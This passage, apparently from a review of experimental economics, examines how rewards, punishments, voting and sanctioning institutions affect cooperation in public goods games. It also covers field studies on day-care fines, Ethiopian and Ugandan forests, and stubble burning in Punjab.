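| Both | 15.2 | 29.1 | 24.1 | 29.1 |

The combined scheme doubled contributions but left social welfare slightly lower than in groups with no institution, because the extra contributions were worth 4.6 units per player and the punishments destroyed 5. This institution punishes someone every round, however well the group cooperates, so it can't save money the way a threat does when people obey it and no one has to be punished. If the punishment is a fine that the institution keeps, the combined scheme is the best by a wide margin.

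### What the players were responding to

Dong, Zhang and Tao then fitted an equation to each player's choices:

$$C_t = b_1\,C_{t-1} + b_2\,\bar C_{t-1} + b_3\,R_{t-1} + b_4\,P_{t-1}$$

C is the player's own contribution, C̄ is the average contribution of the other three, and R and P are the reward and punishment the player received in the previous round. If players learned from being punished, b₄ would be clearly positive. On average, both b₃ and b₄ were below 0.05, so an incentive of 20 units changed the next contribution by less than 1 unit. In almost every treatment, the effect was not significantly different from zero.

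Players raised their contributions after being punished, but they had usually given less than the rest of their group, and such players tend to move towards the others anyway. The weight on other people's contributions, b₂, was between 0.53 and 0.55 with or without an institution. The weight on the player's own previous contribution, b₁, was 0.33 without incentives, 0.32 with rewards, 0.40 with punishments and 0.44 with both. When b₁ and b₂ add up to 1, a group in which everybody gives 10 goes on giving 10. Contributions held up under the combined scheme because the sum was 0.97, and decayed under reward because it was 0.85.

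Dong, Zhang and Tao found no significant evidence that players copied the highest earner, which without incentives means contributing less, or that they chose whatever maximised their payoff. Players followed what others gave and largely ignored what others earned. The models still rank the schemes correctly, but incentives seem to work differently from how the models assume. The institution's existence changed how people played from the start, but receiving its incentives changed almost nothing.

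Dong, Zhang and Tao call b₁ a measure of self-interest, but it only measures how closely players repeat their own contributions, so someone who gives all 20 units every round has a b₁ of 1. An average reaction to punishment near zero could also occur because some players respond by giving more and others by giving less.

Whether a central body provided the incentives may matter less than one would expect. Dong, Zhang and Tao cite a meta-analysis in which incentives had similar effects whether peers or an institution provided them.

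### Letting groups vote

In *Choosing the carrot or the stick* (Sutter, Haigner and Kocher, 2008), groups of four played ten rounds of the standard game with no incentives, peer reward or peer punishment. The experimenters imposed one of these systems on 50 groups and let the members of 60 others vote on which to use. Where rewards or punishments were available, a player could spend 1 token on each of the others to raise or lower that member's earnings by either 1 token (weak) or 3 tokens (strong).

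Voting cost 10 tokens, and those who did not vote had to accept the result. Voters marked every system they found acceptable and repeated the ballot until they all agreed on one, which took one group 103 ballots.

| System | Imposed: contribution | Imposed: earnings | Groups that adopted it | Adopted: contribution | Adopted: earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, weak incentives on offer | 6.5 | 23.9 | 25 of 40 | 5.5 | 23.3 |
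| Weak punishment | 8.8 | 24.4 | 5 of 40 | 16.1 | 29.3 |
| Weak reward | 6.6 | 24.0 | 10 of 40 | 8.5 | 25.1 |
| None, strong incentives on offer | 6.5 | 23.9 | 3 of 20 | 9.2 | 25.5 |
| Strong punishment | 12.1 | 24.8 | 0 of 20 | – | – |
| Strong reward | 11.2 | 29.4 | 17 of 20 | 14.6 | 32.1 |

The earnings are per round and leave out the voting fee, which comes to 1 token per round for each voter.

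When the experimenters imposed strong incentives, reward and punishment raised contributions by similar amounts, but only reward raised earnings much. Players punished in 20% of the possible cases, and each punishment destroyed 4 tokens, for a loss of about 2.4 tokens per player per round. They rewarded in 44% of cases, and each reward created 2 tokens, for a gain of about 2.6. So the whole advantage of reward came from the value of the rewards, as in the peer experiments described earlier.

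Voters seem to have anticipated this, since no group chose strong punishment. Weak rewards only redistribute money, and most groups that were offered weak incentives preferred to have none. In a survey after the game, however, 47 of the people who had not voted on weak incentives said they would vote next time, and 27 of those 47 would have picked punishment.

Groups contributed more under systems they had adopted than under systems imposed on them. With weak punishment, contributions were 16.1 tokens in groups that adopted it and 8.8 in groups that had it imposed. Sutter and colleagues call this a premium for democratic participation, and suggest that a vote signals that members intend to use the system. The evidence for weak punishment is thin, though, because only five groups adopted it, one of them by a random draw after nobody voted, and groups willing to adopt punishment probably differ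 from other groups to begin with. Voters gave about 4 tokens more than non-voters in the first round, but the difference had disappeared by the second.

Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010) dealt with the selection problem by letting a computer sometimes override the vote, to compare people who had voted the same way. They still found that a policy raised cooperation more when the group had chosen it, but Kingsley and Brown (2016) found no such benefit. Letting a group choose its policy probably makes the policy more effective in some settings, but the size of this effect is unclear.

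### Moving to a better system

People who vote on a system before the game have not yet tried it. In *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions* (Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach, 2006), the 12 members of a session instead chose anew in each of 30 rounds between a community without incentives and one in which members could reward or punish each other. Each token spent on reward gave the recipient one token, and each token spent on punishment took away three. Before choosing, members could see how both communities had done on average so far.

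At first, only 37% of participants joined the community with sanctions. Its members earned about 39 tokens in the first round, compared with 44 in the other community, because they punished free riders heavily. By the last round, 93% had joined and were contributing nearly everything.

The original experiment had only 84 participants. *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited* (Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues, 2023) repeated it with 1,008 people in seven European cities. The table gives results for the last round, in which a player earned 52 if everybody in the community contributed everything and 40 if nobody contributed anything.

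| Laboratory | Share choosing sanctions | Contribution with sanctions (of 20) | Earnings with sanctions | Earnings without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93% | 19.3 | 51.4 | 41.9 |
| Zurich | 97% | 19.8 | 50.1 | 41.2 |
| Utrecht | 92% | 18.2 | 49.1 | 41.3 |
| Valencia | 92% | 10.7 | 45.3 | 40.8 |
| Nuremberg | 88% | 18.9 | 50.6 | 42.0 |
| Warsaw | 83% | 18.0 | 45.8 | 41.4 |
| Bologna | 81% | 16.1 | 48.0 | 41.8 |
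| Oxford | 64% | 14.4 | 42.6 | 41.3 |

Five of the seven laboratories met all the criteria that Lo Iacono and colleagues had set in advance. In Oxford and Warsaw, the difference in earnings was not statistically significant. Members of the sanctioning community earned less at first in every laboratory, but the time they needed to recover these losses varied a good deal. In the original experiment, they earned about 6 tokens less per round than the others at the beginning and about 6 more after round five. In Valencia, they earned nearly 7 less at the beginning and only about 2 more afterwards, so they would have needed some 15 further rounds to catch up and would still have been behind after ten rounds.

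All seven laboratories in this replication are in Europe. Lo Iacono and colleagues mention a similar result from Turkey, but none of the replication's participants came from the places where Herrmann and colleagues found the most antisocial punishment.

Payoff-driven copying explains some of this migration. Free riders in the community without sanctions earned the most in the first round, and their number rose in the second. From about the fifth round, high contributors in the community with sanctions earned more, and people moved there. But copying high earners doesn't explain why newcomers adopted the local custom of punishing as well as contributing, since they would have earned more by contributing and leaving the punishing to others. Gürerk and colleagues found that 63% of newcomers started punishing as soon as they arrived, and 27% went straight from contributing nothing to contributing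 everything.

Their analysis also found that each punishment token a player received raised that player's next contribution by 0.44 tokens, while rewards had no reliable effect. The estimate did not control for the rest of the community's contributions. If low contributors drift towards the average anyway, as they did in Beijing, the true effect of punishment is smaller.

When Gürerk and colleagues later offered reward and punishment separately, a community with punishment alone did as well as one with both, while contributions in a community with reward alone started fairly high and then decayed. In another of their experiments, team leaders chose between rewarding and punishing. Nearly all began with rewards, and most had switched to punishment by the end.

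This can be reconciled with the seemingly opposite result of Sutter and colleagues' vote, because people avoid punishment when they choose once and in advance but come to choose it when they can watch the results for 30 rounds. The early losses might also be avoidable. In *Social Norms, Endogenous Sorting and the Culture of Cooperation* (2018), peer sanctions raised welfare quickly, with little need for punishment, when participants could both move between systems and try to agree on what members should contribute.

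### Paying for a police force in advance

Traulsen and colleagues tested the pool punishment model of Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues with 100 volunteers in groups of five. In each round, players could sit out and receive €0.40 or join a public goods game. Those who joined could contribute €0.50, which the experimenters multiplied by 3.1. Players could also pay €0.50 towards a "police" before they knew what anybody had contributed, and each payment cost every offender €1. Some versions replaced the police with punishment of individuals afterwards, at the same price, and others offered both.

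For the first ten rounds of the main game, only people who contributed nothing counted as offenders. Few players paid for the police when it was the only form of punishment. For the next 15 rounds, contributors who had not paid for punishment also counted as offenders. In groups that could use both the police and individual punishment, a majority paid for the police in 87.5% of the last ten rounds, and individual punishment almost disappeared.

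The model had predicted both this switch and the fall in earnings that came with it. Average earnings fell by about a third, to roughly €0.51 per round, only €0.11 more than players would have earned by not taking part. This was close to the most these groups could earn under the system, since each player earns €1.05 − €0.50 = €0.55 when everybody contributes and pays for the police.

The experiment supports the model's outcome more than its mechanism. A player who refuses to pay when the other four do saves €0.50 and loses €4, and with an incentive this large, copying, calculation and caution all lead to the same choice. The rounds with fines for non-payers also always followed ten rounds without them, so part of the change could reflect experience.

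The experimenters imposed the rule that made the police stable. Hilbe and colleagues (2014) tested whether people would choose it, by offering authorities with and without punishment for those who don't pay. When participants could switch between the two in every round, they tended to choose the authority that didn't punish non-payers. When they voted once and had to accept the majority's decision for the rest of the game, they preferred the strict authority and were better off as a result. Models of optional participation treat the freedom to leave as a help to cooperation, but here the freedom to leave in every round weakened the institution compared with a binding vote.

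### When an incentive changes the motive

The models add the incentive s to a fixed payoff gap g. The best-known evidence against a fixed gap comes from a field study, *A Fine Is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), which followed ten private day-care centres in Haifa for 20 weeks. After four weeks, six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, less than $3 at the time, for parents who picked up a child ten or more minutes late. The number of late parents rose steadily to about twice its earlier level and stayed there after the centres dropped the fine.

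One explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping the teachers waiting, and the fine turned the wait into a service they could buy. Suppose a parent values being late at g and avoiding guilt at m. Without a fine, the parent is late if g > m. If a fine of s replaces the guilt, the parent is late if g > s, so any fine smaller than m makes lateness more common. Another explanation, which Gneezy and Rustichini also considered, is that parents had not known how the centre would react to lateness, and inferred from the small fine that nothing worse would happen.

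The day-care study covered only ten centres and tested one very small fine, so it provides no evidence about large fines. *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000), by the same two researchers, found that tiny payments lowered people's performance while larger ones raised it. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes (2012) reviewed 50 experiments on incentives and social motives and found that incentives often weakened people's willingness to cooperate for its own sake and sometimes, though less often, strengthened it. Incentives can therefore undermine this willingness, but they do not always do so, and the direction of the effect depends on what people infer from the incentive about the situation.

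Incentives can also weaken peer enforcement. Fuster and Meier (2009), in *Another Hidden Cost of Incentives*, added a monetary incentive to a public goods game with peer punishment. The incentive led players to punish free riders less harshly, and average contributions were no higher than without it. In an experiment by Aquino, Gazzale and Jacobson, one player sent another a wage and hoped for cooperation in return. Players who could punish sent lower wages, and cooperation fell because the recipients cooperated less when they were shown less trust. Punishment worked best when it was strong and the punisher had committed to it beforehand, but even then its costs exceeded its benefits until the very end.

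Most experiments end when the incentive does. In *Long-lasting effects of incentives and social preference* (2022), groups of four played 30 rounds, during which an incentive was introduced and later removed. Monetary punishment produced the highest contributions, but they dropped abruptly once it ended. A simple recommendation to contribute raised contributions less, but its effect lasted longer. This is a problem for the cost-saving schemes that stop paying once cooperation is common, because they rely on the population being no less cooperative after the payments stop than it was before they began.

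### Forests and farm smoke

Outside the laboratory, an institution rarely knows the payoff gap, cannot easily see who cooperates, and has to persuade people that it will pay.

Rustagi, Engel and Kosfeld (2010) studied 49 groups in Ethiopia that manage forests in common. They used a small experiment to measure how willing members were to cooperate if others did, and compared the results with the state of each group's forest. Groups with more of these conditional cooperators had healthier forests, partly because these members spent more time patrolling. This fits the Beijing finding that people respond to what others contribute. However, the result is a correlation, and a well-kept forest may also make people more cooperative.

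*Cash for carbon* (Jayachandran et al., 2017) reports a randomised trial in 121 Ugandan villages. In about half of them, forest owners could earn $28 a year for each hectare they left standing. Over two years, tree cover fell by 4.2% in these villages and by 9.1% in the others. The estimated benefit of the delayed carbon emissions was 2.4 times the cost of the programme. But about nine-tenths of the forest survived even where nobody paid for it, so much of the money probably went to owners for trees they would have kept. This matches the models, in which rewards become more expensive as more people cooperate. Two years is also too short to tell what happens after the payments end.

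Smoke from farmers burning crop stubble in Punjab pollutes air that everybody shares. In *Money (Not) to Burn*, Jack, Jayachandran and colleagues (2023) offered randomly chosen farmers payments for not burning. The usual contract, which pays only after an inspector has checked the field, did not measurably reduce burning, and its payments went to farmers who would not have burned anyway. When farmers received part of the money in advance with no conditions, compliance rose by 8 to 12 percentage points and satellite images showed less burning, even though this left a smaller reward for complying.

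In the models, a smaller reward for cooperating can only produce less cooperation. The farmers, however, needed cash before the harvest was cleared, and some may have doubted that the money would ever come. A model that gives every cooperator the impact s as soon as the institution spends θ leaves out both problems, which make it harder to work out in advance how large a budget an institution needs.
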